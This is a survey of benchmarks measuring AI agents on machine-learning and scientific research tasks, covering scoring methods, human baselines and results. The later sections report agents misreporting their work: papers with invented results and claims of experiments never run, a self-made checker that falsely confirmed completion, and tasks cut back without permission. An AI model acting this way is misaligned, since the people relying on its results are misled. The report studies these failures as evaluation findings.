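The results varied even when runs were repeated without any alterations. GPT-5.2 did nine of the tasks four times each, and Fa and colleagues measured the overlap between its answers as the number of items two answers shared, divided by the number that appeared in either. The overlap averaged 0.48 over the nine tasks. (The paper gives 0.43, apparently because it counts the tenth task, which ran only once, as zero.) The overlap was perfect in two tasks, including one that looked for the genetic cause of cystic fibrosis, but almost zero in the comparison of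 genomes.

Some of this variation is legitimate, since the agent chose different settings or statistical methods that an expert might also have chosen. Fa and colleagues expect agents to become more consistent if users specify the software versions, settings and reference data in advance. A laboratory that does this has to make some decisions it might have wanted to leave to the agent.

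## MLE-bench, PaperBench and the replication of published papers

Like data analysis, machine-learning research takes place entirely on a computer, and OpenAI has tested agents on it with two benchmarks. In MLE-bench, agents enter past machine-learning competitions, where each solution receives a single score. In PaperBench, they replicate published studies from scratch, and grading one attempt can take hundreds of separate judgments.

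### Medals on Kaggle

The website Kaggle hosts machine-learning competitions in which teams train models on one part of a dataset and submit predictions for the rest, whose answers are hidden. For *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) chose 75 finished competitions with combined prizes of nearly $2 million, including predicting how mRNA vaccines degrade and finding ink in scans of ancient scrolls. They estimated that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution to 22 of them in under two hours, excluding the time needed to train the models. Another 38 would take two to ten hours, and the other 15 longer.

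An agent has 24 hours and one graphics processor for each competition. It must train a separate model to make the predictions, so it can't simply fill in answers it remembers, and it may not look up other people's solutions. Grading code then places its score on the competition's final leaderboard and awards the medal that a human team would have received:

| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
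|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 99 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100 to 249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250 to 999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of all teams |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of all teams |

In a competition with 1,500 teams, an agent needs to finish in the top 150 for a bronze medal and in the top 13 for gold. With 60 teams, 24th place is enough for bronze. The benchmark score is the share of attempts that earn a medal of any color.

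When MLE-bench launched in October 2024, the best agent was OpenAI's o1-preview in a scaffold called AIDE, which won medals in 16.9% of attempts. With eight attempts at each competition, it won at least one medal in 34.1% of competitions. If its chance of a medal had been 16.9% in every competition, eight independent attempts would have won at least one medal in about 77% of them. Its successes were evidently concentrated in certain competitions, and trying again seldom helped in the others. Chan and colleagues observed that agents did well when a familiar approach worked but had trouble recovering from mistakes.

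More time and hardware also helped less than one might expect. GPT-4o's score rose from 8.7% to 11.8% when it had 100 hours instead of 24. A second graphics processor made no clear difference, and in the logs the researchers read, the agent never tried to use it.

The scaffold had a larger effect. GPT-4o scored 8.7% with AIDE, a scaffold built for Kaggle competitions, but only 4.4% and 0.8% with two general-purpose scaffolds. This was partly because it often stopped early in those two, sometimes within minutes, whereas AIDE kept prompting it to improve its solution. Famou-Agent scored 43.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro in October 2025, and its second version scored 59.6% with the same model two months later. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) also found large differences between scaffolds running the same model. Rising scores on MLE-bench are therefore due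 to better scaffolds as well as better models.

### Leaked labels and other faults

As of April 2026, the top entry on MLE-bench's public leaderboard was Disarray, a system that combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It scored 77.8%, but its developers note that it used leaked test labels, the answers the agent is supposed to predict. Two systems based on Gemini 3 Pro shared the highest score without such a note, 61.3%, and one of them took only 12 hours. Entries without a note may still be affected by leakage, because the notes rely on developers to disclose it and the leaderboard has included them only for entries since April 2025.

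The benchmark's maintainers have listed faults in 11 of the 75 competitions. In four of them, the files given to the agent reveal the answers. In one of these, the agent must predict which requests for a free pizza on an internet forum will succeed, but the data include a field for the giver's name, so a name in that field shows that the request succeeded. The other three leaks are in competitions on recognizing gestures, locating a phone and marking structures in images of kidneys.

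Other faults make medals easier to win or less meaningful. In a speech-recognition competition, recordings of the same people can appear in both the training and test data, so a model may do well partly because it was trained on their voices. In three other competitions, human leaderboard scores are so close that a tiny improvement can move an agent from the middle to the top.

The known leaks probably don't explain most of Disarray's lead. Four competitions out of 75 can add at most 5.3 percentage points to a score, but Disarray is 16.4 points ahead of the best entries without a note. The rest of the gap could come from unlisted leaks or from a real advantage in combining several models. The maintainers have postponed corrections until a second version of the benchmark because changing the tasks now would invalidate existing entries.

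Contamination is another possible problem, since winners often describe their methods online. Chan and colleagues rewrote the descriptions of all 75 competitions to disguise their origins, and GPT-4o did about as well as before (8.4%, compared with 8.5%). It also did no better on competitions whose web pages and discussions it seemed very familiar with. These results suggest that memorization did not inflate GPT-4o's score much. They are weaker evidence about the newer models at the top of the leaderboard, which may have memorized more.

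### Kaggle entrants as an expert baseline

Kaggle's leaderboards give MLE-bench a much larger human comparison than most benchmarks have. However, the people and the agents worked under different conditions:

| Difference | Side it favors |
|---|---|
| Agents can use methods and tools that appeared after the competition | Agents |
| Agents may have seen the winners' solutions in training | Agents |
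| People often had weeks or months, while agents have 24 hours | People |
| People could usually submit several times a day and see a score, while agents learn only whether their file is valid | People |
| Agents usually face a new test set, taken from the original training data | Unclear |

The new test sets are probably the least serious of these differences. Kaggle often keeps the original test answers secret, so OpenAI built new test sets from part of the training data. Chan and colleagues checked that sample submissions scored similarly on the old and new sets, and expect the scores to be comparable on average.

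Newer tools could help agents a great deal, especially in the oldest competitions. The bird song and whale call competitions date from 2013, so an agent that enters them now benefits from more than a decade of progress in machine learning. It is hard to say whether this outweighs the original entrants' extra time and feedback.

A medal also doesn't always indicate expert work. Anyone can enter a typical Kaggle competition, and in a small one a bronze medal requires only a place in the top 40%. Chan and colleagues compare a perfect score on MLE-bench to the achievements of the best competitors, since only nine people have won medals in 75 different competitions. This comparison makes a high score look more impressive than it is, because those nine people needed time as well as skill to win that many medals, whereas testers can run an agent on all 75 competitions at once.

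Past entrants' results are a useful standard for judging the quality of an agent's solutions, but they aren't a fair expert baseline for its ability to produce them. A score of 61.3% means the agent's solutions would have won medals in about 46 of the competitions if it had submitted them at the time. It doesn't show how the agent would do against skilled people with the same 24 hours and today's tools.

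### PaperBench and its scoring tree

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that Kaggle competitions leave out part of research, because the organizers have already stated the problem, cleaned the data and chosen what to measure. An agent that replicates a paper has more to work out. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) has agents reproduce the experiments in 20 papers from a leading 2024 machine-learning conference. The agents receive each paper and some clarifications from its authors, but may not look at the authors' code.

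This is much harder than CORE-Bench, where the agent receives the researchers' code and has to run it correctly. Even then, the results can depend on how the agent runs the code. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a case study of CORE-Bench, describes a task whose program sets its random seed at the start, so an agent that runs only the relevant calculation gets different random samples than one that runs the whole program. An agent that writes its own code has many more such details to get right.

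A PaperBench submission must include a script that runs all the experiments. The testers copy the submission to a fresh computer and run the script there, so that they can tell real results from numbers that the agent merely typed in. They then grade the submission against a rubric that one of the paper's authors helped to write. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 conditions of three types:

- Code: does the program appear to implement this part of the paper correctly?
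- Execution: did this part of the experiment actually run?
- Results: do the numbers support the paper's finding?

Each rubric is a tree, with broad goals at the top and individual conditions at the ends of the branches. A condition scores 1 if the submission meets it and 0 otherwise. The score of each goal is the weighted average of the items directly below it:

score = (*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ)

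Here *s* is an item's score and *w* is its weight, which reflects its importance and not its difficulty. The same calculation at each level leads up to a score for the whole paper. An invented paper about a new way to train an image classifier might have this small tree:

| Goal (weight) | Condition (weight) | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the methods (3) | The new training method is correct (2) | Code | 1 |
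| | The older method, for comparison, is correct (1) | Code | 0 |
| Compare them (2) | The program tests both on the same images (1) | Code | 1 |
| | The comparison runs to the end (1) | Execution | 1 |
| | The new method wins by about the published margin (2) | Results | 0 |

The agent scores 2/3 on the first goal and 2/4 on the second, so its score for the paper is (3 × 2/3 + 2 × 2/4) / 5 = 60%, even though it failed to reproduce the finding.

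PaperBench's overall score is the average over the 20 papers. A paper with 1,963 conditions therefore counts no more than one with 69.

In the main test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with 21.0%, and o1 came second with 13.2%. Each agent made three attempts at each paper, with up to 12 hours per attempt. All the models except Claude often stopped early, so Starace and colleagues also tried a scaffold that kept them from stopping early. This raised o1's score to 24.4% but lowered Claude's to 16.1%, perhaps because the new prompts suited OpenAI's models better. Since scores depended on the setup, the 21.0% should not be read as the limit of what models could do at the time.

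Nearly all of the agents' success was in writing code:

| | Code | Execution | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, main scaffold | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| o1, scaffold without early stopping | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| People, best attempts at three papers | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

The agents' scripts ran for an average of five and a half minutes, although the limit was 12 hours. Many of them probably skipped most of the experiments.

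Expert graders needed tens of hours for each paper, so a model judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, graded each attempt for about $66. To check the judge, Starace and colleagues compared its marks with experts' marks on partial replications of five papers. The judge's F1 score was 0.83, where 1 would be perfect agreement and random marks would score 0.49.

The judge was most reliable on results (F1 score of 0.94) and least reliable on code (0.72). This is a significant weakness because the agents earned nearly all their points on code. Random errors tend to cancel out over hundreds of conditions, but a judge that consistently scores too high or too low would shift the whole score.

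### How people scored 41.4%

Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had, or were studying for, doctorates in machine learning. They collected three independent attempts to replicate each of four papers. Participants were assigned the papers they felt most confident about, worked part-time over four weeks, and could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. After the first week, the researchers graded the attempts and let only the best one for each paper continue.

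One of these four attempts ended after 24 hours of work. The other three reached 48 hours and averaged 41.4%, compared with 26.6% for o1 on the same papers. The 48 hours include time when experiments ran unattended on a participant's computer.

The human figure is therefore an average of the best of three attempts, while an agent's score is an average of all its attempts. If three people scored 20%, 30% and 40% on a paper, this method would report 40%, although their average was 30%. The human average after 48 hours is unknown because the other attempts had already stopped. The best attempt is a reasonable estimate of what a strong expert can do, but it overstates what a typical expert would achieve. The human figure also covers only three papers, and could be quite different on another set.

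o1 was ahead of the people for the first several hours, while they were presumably still reading the paper, but its score hardly rose after the first hour. The people kept improving and were ahead after 24 hours. They evidently made better use of additional time than o1 did, which a single score would not have shown.

Even the best human participants met few of the conditions on results, so a low score on PaperBench does not necessarily mean poor work. The highest achievable score is also unclear. Starace and colleagues say the papers' original code would not earn full marks because it is often incomplete or contains bugs.

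### Code-Dev and the scores of 2026

One attempt by o1 at a paper cost about $400, excluding grading. OpenAI therefore released a cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, which skips running the submission and has the judge grade only the conditions on code. This version can give the same work a much higher score. In the invented example above, removing the other two types of condition would leave the first goal at 2/3 and raise the second to 1, so the paper would score 80% instead of 60%.

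o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full test in the scaffold without early stopping. Its scores on the two versions had a correlation of 0.48, so one accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. Starace and colleagues recommend Code-Dev as a rough first indication of a model's performance on the full test.

Two developers reported much higher PaperBench scores in 2026, both using Code-Dev. In February, the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) gave 63.5% for Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and 72.9% for Claude Opus 4.5. In August, Alibaba's Qwen team reported 93.0% for its Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.8% for Claude Fable 5. Qwen's results table lists the test as "PaperBench", and only a note below it mentions Code-Dev.

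Qwen's 93% can't be compared directly with the agents' 21.0% from 16 months earlier or with the human 41.4%. Those two scores come from the full test, in which most of the difficulty lay in running the experiments and matching the results. Qwen also used a different judge, Claude Opus 4.6, and Starace and colleagues' check of o3-mini doesn't show how strict Claude Opus 4.6 is. The human figure also covers only three papers and the best attempts at them.

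Contamination may also have increased. The original code for almost all the papers is online. Starace and colleagues thought the papers were too recent for contamination to affect the models of early 2025, but warned that it could affect later ones. Blocking the relevant web pages during a test doesn't help if the model was trained on them.

It is fairer to compare Qwen's 93.0% with o1's 43.4% on Code-Dev. The improvement is large, even allowing for a different judge and some contamination. Human experts met 72.4% of the code conditions on their three papers, though they had to spend some of their time running experiments. Current models may therefore write code for this kind of paper at least as well as those experts did. Neither developer reports a score on the full test, so it is unclear how often the code would reproduce the published results.

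### PAPERBENCHX and running the experiment

*PAPERBENCHX*, released by UniPat AI in October 2026, gives some idea of what happens when current agents have to run their experiments too. Its 93 tasks come from other sciences, and most of them involve specialized simulation software. Three models appear both there and in Qwen's results:

| Model | PaperBench Code-Dev | *PAPERBENCHX*, partial credit | *PAPERBENCHX*, full completion |
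|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 93.0% | 46.8% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5% | 55.1% | 9.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.8% | 58.0% | 11.8% |

The three models rank in the opposite order on the two benchmarks. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and the benchmarks differ in subject, scaffold, judge and whether the code has to run. Still, a score near 90% on Code-Dev doesn't imply that an agent can complete a replication in another field.

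One of the public tasks illustrates the work. The agent receives a paper about a grating, a stack of thin layers with narrow slots cut through it, which strongly reflects or transmits light at certain wavelengths. It has seven hours to reproduce these resonances with Meep, a program that simulates light. The rubric divides the work into three stages:

1. Modeling: the agent builds the grating with the right layers and slots, in four versions with different slot widths and one with no slots.
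2. Execution: it simulates all five versions and saves the raw output.
3. Validation: it finds the resonances and confirms them with a second kind of calculation. It must also show that the light leaving the grating adds up to the light that entered, and that a finer simulation gives nearly the same answer.

The agent can see the paper's published values, so it could easily produce a convincing table without simulating anything. To prevent this, the testers delete all its output, rerun its program from scratch without internet access and grade only the new output.

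GPT-6 Astra completed the most tasks, 13 (13.98%), followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 12. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 11 of the tasks, and Claude Opus 5 did those in its place. The order of the top two could easily have been different, since they were one task apart and each task had only one graded result. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the ten models tested, also graded the conditions that required scientific judgment, and it might have favored its own work or that of its successor.

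These problems affect the low rate of full completion less, because it holds for every agent. Seventy-one of the tasks were not completed by any agent. Every task has a working solution, but *PAPERBENCHX* has no expert baseline. Building and checking a task took about ten hours of expert work on average, so some specialists might also run out of time with only the paper and seven hours.

Average partial credit also varied widely by subject, from 34% for radio-frequency filters to 84% for computational materials science. About three quarters of the tasks concern antennas or optical devices, while only five are in biology and four in materials science. The overall score therefore mainly measures how well agents simulate radio waves and light.

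Agents did worst at validation:

| | Modeling | Execution | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.7% | 69.4% | 52.8% |
| Average of ten agents | 62.7% | 61.8% | 42.9% |

Some validation failures must result from earlier errors, since a wrong model usually gives wrong results. But agents also failed when the first two stages had gone well. They scored at least 80% on both modeling and execution in 304 attempts, but fully completed only 53 of these (17%).

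Agents that took more turns did not reliably score higher. Claude Fable 5.1 took an average of 113 turns per task and earned almost as much partial credit as GPT-6 Astra, which took 349. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took 373 turns and scored only 45%. The developers suggest that decisions early in a task may matter more, because an agent that misunderstands the experiment can spend hours running the wrong one.

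In one task, agents had to simulate a set of eight antennas for a smartphone. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 both ran the proper software and reproduced several secondary results, such as how well the antennas were isolated from one another. Neither reproduced the main result, that the antennas accept power efficiently at the intended frequencies. GPT-6 Astra recorded a critical length as a parameter but never used it in the model. It scored 43.5%, slightly more than Claude Opus 5, which took more than twice as many turns.

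Another task was to simulate 39 versions of a device that guides light into a chip. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 all earned full marks for execution, yet each got some of the physics wrong. Kimi K3 had the best score for modeling, 83.6%, but one of its main simulations returned "not a number", which means a calculation had failed. The developers recommend checking one case of each kind before running all 39, and stopping as soon as a result is missing or impossible.

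## Tests that ask agents to go beyond published research

Several benchmarks from 2026 require agents to improve on an established solution or complete a new study, rather than replicate a known result. Agents are far better at improving a solution than at completing a study. *REE* (Xuan, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 beat expert solutions on 86 of 100 scientific problems. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the same model wrote follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, and none of the follow-ups met all of the scientists' conditions.

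Each problem in REE has a score that an agent can try to raise. An agent writing a research paper has no such score, so it has to decide for itself whether its results are sound and when the work is finished.

### Improving on a known solution

REE (Research Entrance Exam) takes its problems from active research in 23 fields. An agent starts with a solution that already works and has up to 12 hours to improve it. Hidden tests then decide the final score, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026). GPT-6.1 Sol came close to Claude Opus 5.5, beating the expert solution on 81% of the problems. The other two agents tested, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.7, also beat the expert solution on some problems.

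In *FrontierCS 2*, Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) set a similar challenge in computer science. For all but one of their 48 tasks, they took the code released with a paper and deleted the part that implemented the paper's main contribution. The agent has to write a replacement that beats the original. In *NatureBench*, agents receive data from papers in *Nature*'s sister journals, but not the papers' methods, and try to equal or beat the published results.

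| | REE | FrontierCS 2 | NatureBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 | 48 | 90 |
| Starting point | A working solution | A program with its key part missing | Data and a description of the problem |
| Time limit | 12 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Standard | An established expert solution | The authors' own code | The result in the paper |
| Best agent | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
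| Its result | Beat the standard on 86% | Beat it on 58% | Matched it on 47.8% and beat it by more than 10% on 17.8% |

The three results don't form a trend. Claude Opus 4.7 is an older model, and it had less time and no working solution to start from.

FrontierCS 2 has an especially strict standard. An agent can submit code changes whenever it likes and see how each submission scores on a set of practice workloads. It has no internet access, so it can't download the original researchers' code. At the end it chooses one version, which passes only if it beats the researchers' code on every measure and every workload in a final set that includes new cases. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 28 of the 48 tasks, with one attempt at each. There were 16 tasks that no agent passed in the original comparison of 12 agents. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*, reports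 that two Gemini 4 models later passed 26 each, so the top position could easily change if the agents tried again.

No agent passed a task on speeding up video generation software. The published method saves time by calculating some parts of each image exactly and estimating the others. To pass, an agent's version has to take at least 4% less time on every test clip, with almost no loss on three measures of image quality. GPT-6 Astra measured the error in its estimates directly, whereas the published method predicts it. It also corrected a bias in that method. Its version was faster on every clip and closer to the exact calculation on average, but it failed because two clips fell short on image quality.

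Most attempts that beat the authors' code on the overall score failed on at least one measure or workload, so many more would have counted as wins under a looser standard.

In AI engineering, *Singularity-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat human-built systems on all six tasks. Other agents were much less reliable, and six of the eleven scored zero on the task about inference (running a trained model).

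### What NatureBench's percentages mean

NatureBench covers fields from protein biology to physics, which use very different measures, so its developers convert each result into a relative gap:

gap = (agent's result − published result) / |published result|

The gap's sign is reversed for measures where lower is better. An agent matches the paper if the gap is zero or more, and clearly surpasses it if the gap is above 0.1 (10%).

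The 10% requirement is sometimes impossible to meet. If a paper reports 0.92 on a scale that ends at 1, even a perfect result is only 8.7% higher. The 17.8% figure may therefore understate how often Claude Opus 4.7 made a worthwhile improvement. The model also came close on many of the tasks where it fell short, and its median result was only 0.7% worse than the published one.

NatureBench probably also makes agents look better by letting them submit repeatedly and see how each version scores against the hidden answers. They can then keep a version that happens to suit that data. FrontierCS 2 reduces this problem by adding new cases to the final test. NatureBench does use a model judge to reject dishonest shortcuts, such as invented output. The judge rejected 13 of GPT-5.5's 90 results and none of Claude Opus 4.7's.

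The developers attribute 45% of the failures to a wrong choice of method and 24% to too little computing time. But another of their results suggests that knowing the right method is often not enough. While checking the tasks, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the original papers and told it to follow the published methods. It came within 5% of the published result, or beat it, on 30 tasks. Without the papers, it had fully matched or beaten the result on 33. The model was apparently no better at carrying out a proven method than at finding its own way to get a good score.

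### What it means to beat an expert

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol overtook REE's expert solutions within the first two hours on average. Xuan found that the models' best solutions mostly adapted or combined established methods.

Such quick wins suggest that many of the expert solutions had room for improvement. This is unsurprising, because researchers who develop a method usually need to show that it works better than earlier ones, and may have little reason to keep tuning it for one test. An agent in REE has a working solution, a clear target and 12 hours to try variations. REE compares the solutions under similar conditions, so it is good evidence that the agents' solutions were better, but it doesn't show that the agents would beat an expert who spent the same 12 hours trying to raise the same score.

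Adapting known methods is also a large part of ordinary science. Most of the papers behind NatureBench applied an established method to a new scientific problem. However, agents tend to adapt problems in one way, by turning them into familiar prediction problems, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. They did this in 45.5% of the successful attempts that the developers analyzed. This approach can produce excellent predictions without explaining why they hold, which scientists often want to know.

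One task in FrontierCS 2 shows that a combination of known ideas can still be inventive. It concerns looking up a database entry without revealing to the server which entry the user wants. In the authors' version, the server sends the answer along with a correction value for every group of entries. The user needs only one of these values, but asking for it alone would reveal where the previous lookup went. Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced the correction values with two checksums, borrowing a technique that lets a disk array recover from two failures. The user already knows which two groups could have changed, so two checksums are enough to recover the missing value. This made each lookup 27% smaller, according to Faisal.

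This solution's score did not stand out. GPT-6.1 Sol scored slightly higher with a far smaller saving, and Mang and colleagues discovered the idea only by reading the agents' code. A win rate therefore can't show how many wins came from careful tuning and how many from a new idea.

A win can also have drawbacks that the score doesn't measure. In another task, agents redesigned a circuit that decides which packet of data a network should send next. Claude Opus 5.5 produced the fastest circuit and earned the highest score, but its circuit was also among the largest and can't handle queues as big as those the original was designed for. Gemini 4 Argon's circuit also beat the original and is roughly the same size as it, so an engineer might well prefer that one.

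### Fifteen studies that nobody had done

Lee and colleagues wanted to test agents on open questions, which have no answer to grade against. They recruited ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, and had them propose follow-up studies to 15 of their own papers. As far as the scientists knew, nobody had published these studies, and each would be worth publishing if done well. All can be done on a computer.

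For example, one paper is about predicting the energy of a group of atoms from a hand-designed description of each atom's surroundings. The agent has to replace that description with one that a model learns from data, and find out whether it is accurate, needs less data and works for other metals. About half of the studies are more exploratory. In one, the agent must determine how much noise in a quantum computer an algorithm can tolerate. No single number measures success in that study, and the agent has to work out which experiment would answer the question.

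The agents received the original paper with its code and data, could search the internet and had no time limit. For six of the studies, they also had a machine with eight powerful graphics processors. When an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it until it judged its work complete or had run for five rounds.

Nine agents wrote 135 papers. A model judge checked each paper, together with its code and logs, against three conditions:

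- Integrity: the paper contains no invented results or claims that the records fail to support.
- Completeness: the agent has delivered everything that the assignment calls for, such as training logs or a plan written before the tests.
- Sufficiency: the study reaches the standard that the scientist set for success.

Each condition consists of many separate requirements, all of which the agent can read in advance. A paper is valid only if it meets every requirement of all three conditions. None did. GPT-6 Astra came closest:

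| Condition | Met every requirement | Met at least 90% of them |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | 11 of 15 papers (73%) | 13 (87%) |
| Completeness | 1 (7%) | 8 (53%) |
| Sufficiency | 0 | 4 (27%) |

GPT-5.6 Sol met the integrity condition in six papers and Claude Opus 5.5 in four. The other six agents never met it. In total, 114 papers failed, many for more than one reason. In 90 of them, the text did not match the code. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the records, and 68 claimed that the agent had done work it had not. Lee and colleagues call such papers "not honest", but some of the mismatches could result from carelessness, as when an agent changes its code without updating the text.

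Incomplete records were even more common, affecting 128 of the 135 papers. 83 papers missed the scientific targets. The other 52 apparently reached them, or at least the judge did not fault them for missing the targets, but they failed for other reasons.

### A checker that copied the mistake

While working on one of its papers, Claude Fable 5 failed to notice that four planned experiments had never started. It had planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings each, but the program it wrote to launch the experiments included these families at only one setting. It then wrote a second program to check that every experiment had finished, but took the list of experiments from the first program instead of the original plan. The checker therefore reported that 41 of 41 experiments were complete, and the agent kept trusting it in later reviews.

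Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 attempts and found overly lenient checking in 58 of them. In 34, the agent recognized that it had missed a requirement but didn't fix the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, developed a method that beat the older one in one test but did worse when it used all the data and when it was tried on three other materials. After many attempts to improve the method, the agent wrote the paper anyway and reported these shortcomings. A scientist might reasonably publish a negative result like this, but the assignment was to reach a certain standard, and the agent had no deadline, so it could have tried a different approach.

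In 21 of the attempts, the agent made the task smaller without permission, for example by running fewer experiments. The paper is inconsistent about whether the 64 attempts include any by GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so these behaviors may be less common in the strongest models.

The slowest agents were not the most successful. DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked for a median of 19.5 hours per paper, compared with 2.9 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, but met far fewer requirements. Individual agents also did no better on the papers they spent longest on.

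### Objections to the zero

GPT-6 Astra was both one of the agents tested and the judge, and it may have scored its own papers too generously, which could have inflated its lead on integrity. Generous scoring can't explain why every agent failed, but judging all of them too strictly could.

Lee and colleagues had the original papers' authors read three of the AI-written follow-ups without knowing which agent had produced them. They then compared the authors' criticisms with the judge's marks:

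| Subject of the criticism | Criticisms | Covered by the requirements | Judge agreed, where covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the study achieved its goal | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| Major weaknesses | 133 | 94% | 83% |
| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 75% | 64% |

The judge evidently detects when a study has missed its goal. It is less reliable on quality, where it agreed with only about half of all the criticisms. For example, one scientist complained that a paper summarized earlier work without explaining how that work motivated the new study, but the judge gave the paper credit for discussing the literature.

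This comparison included no papers by GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't test whether the judge favors its own work. It also starts from the experts' criticisms, so it is better evidence that the judge catches real faults than that it passes acceptable work.

A more serious objection is that a paper must meet every requirement to pass. As with full completion in other benchmarks, a few slips can fail a paper that is mostly right. GPT-6 Astra met 84% of the requirements specific to each study, so it was bound to fail nearly every paper under this rule. The judge's inconsistency makes a perfect score even harder. It marked 52 of the papers four times each, and its four ratings agreed on only about 90% of these requirements. In the main results, a two-to-two tie counted as a failure.

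A different judge might not have arrived at exactly zero. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the same 52 papers four times. It gave one paper differing verdicts on whether it met all three conditions, so it must have accepted that paper at least once. Its overall grades were also less consistent than GPT-6 Astra's. The results at the 90% level are probably more informative than the zero. Even there, at most four of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers could have met all three conditions.

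There is also no expert baseline, so nobody knows how many of the 15 studies a scientist could complete to this standard. Nobody knows whether all of the targets are achievable either, because the studies ask open questions that have no published result to show that someone has succeeded. Some of the record-keeping requirements may be stricter than ordinary scientific practice. Claude Opus 5 wrote the first draft of the requirements, and although the scientists made 112 changes, they may have left in some requirements that they would not have thought of themselves.

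These doubts apply mainly to completeness and sufficiency. The integrity failures are the strongest evidence in the study, because a paper shouldn't claim experiments that never took place, however difficult the question, and that doesn't depend on an expert baseline. They also show the clearest difference between agents, since GPT-6 Astra avoided them in most of its papers.

### Rediscovering a hidden paper

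*ResearchClawBench* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, avoids unattainable targets by using questions that a published paper has already answered. An agent receives raw data and related literature, but not the paper, and has to produce a complete study. The 40 tasks cover ten fields. In one, the agent uses measurements of two black holes to work out which masses a hypothetical particle could have. A score of 50 out of 100 means the study is as good as the hidden paper.

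The best agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 21.5. Among 17 models in a simpler scaffold, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, averaging 20.7. On a task about estimating errors in a quantum computer, the top agent found the main trend, that accuracy falls as the calculation gets longer, but scored only 27 because it left out most of the cross-checks and the error model that supported the paper's conclusion.

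All seven agents scored above 70 for the professionalism of their reports, but these scores had little relation to how much of the scientific content they recovered. A reader who judged the reports by their presentation would often overrate them.

A low score on ResearchClawBench doesn't always mean bad science, however. Experts wrote the rubrics around the hidden papers, and one of the most common errors was an experimental design that differed from the paper's, though some of those designs may have been reasonable alternatives. The judge, GPT-5.1, is supposed to give credit for equally strong evidence, but it can do so only if it recognizes that evidence. The tested models also date from the first half of 2026, so the scores are weak evidence of how the newest models would perform.

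### Scored improvement and complete research

Claude Opus 5.5 also did badly on complete research in another test, so the weak results are not limited to older models or to Lee and colleagues' strict rule. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) has 56 physics projects that agents must carry out from start to finish. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest pass rate, at 46 of 168 attempts (27%). Experts examined all 168 attempts and concluded that the main weakness was a lack of rigor, followed by a lack of expert intuition. Insufficient knowledge of physics and mistakes in execution mattered less. One example of poor rigor was circular checking, which is essentially what Claude Fable 5 did when it checked its experiments against its own faulty list.

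An external score makes this weakness less harmful. If an agent in FrontierCS 2 submits code that is slower than before, it soon finds out, even if its own tests were wrong. In a complete study, a faulty check goes unnoticed unless the agent looks for the fault. The people who design a scored task have also already decided what counts as an improvement, which is one of the harder decisions in research.

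Tasks can be hard for agents even when grading is automatic. At launch, the best model solved only 30% of the 70 scientific workflows in Terminal-Bench-Science, according to Terminal-Bench. GPT-6 Astra fully completed only 14% of the replications in *PAPERBENCHX*, even though it had the published values. Agents seem to do best when they start with something that works, can measure each change and need to improve only a few numbers.

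It is hard to tell how much each of these advantages contributes, because the tests also differ in subject and strictness. One way to find out would be to repeat *Into the Unknown* and show agents the judge's marks while they work. If many more papers then met the conditions, the agents' main problem would be finding their own mistakes, but if few did, the agents would probably be unable to fix them. Agents might learn to satisfy the judge without doing better science, so scientists would also have to read the papers.

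## Research agents observed in real work

In the second half of 2026, several organizations reported how agents performed on work that somebody needed, or left large groups of agents to do research for weeks. Such studies can hold agents to the standard that an employer applies to people. They also cover awkward tasks that projects require but few benchmark designers would include, because designers choose tasks they can grade. However, the reporting organization often has an interest in the result and seldom knows how the work would have gone without agents.

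| Setting | Sample | What people did | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI | Six models, 11 tasks from its own work | Set the tasks and graded the output | The best models met 65% of the conditions for an employee's work |
| OpenAI's research staff | Tasks that researchers gave to agents | Chose what to delegate | Agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help |
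| 35 laboratories | 936 agents over twelve weeks | Set topics and budgets | Agents checked code well but had few new ideas |
| Alignment research at Anthropic | Ten measurable failures of AI models | 28 researchers proposed rival methods | The agents' best methods beat the researchers' |

### Epoch's attempt to automate its own jobs

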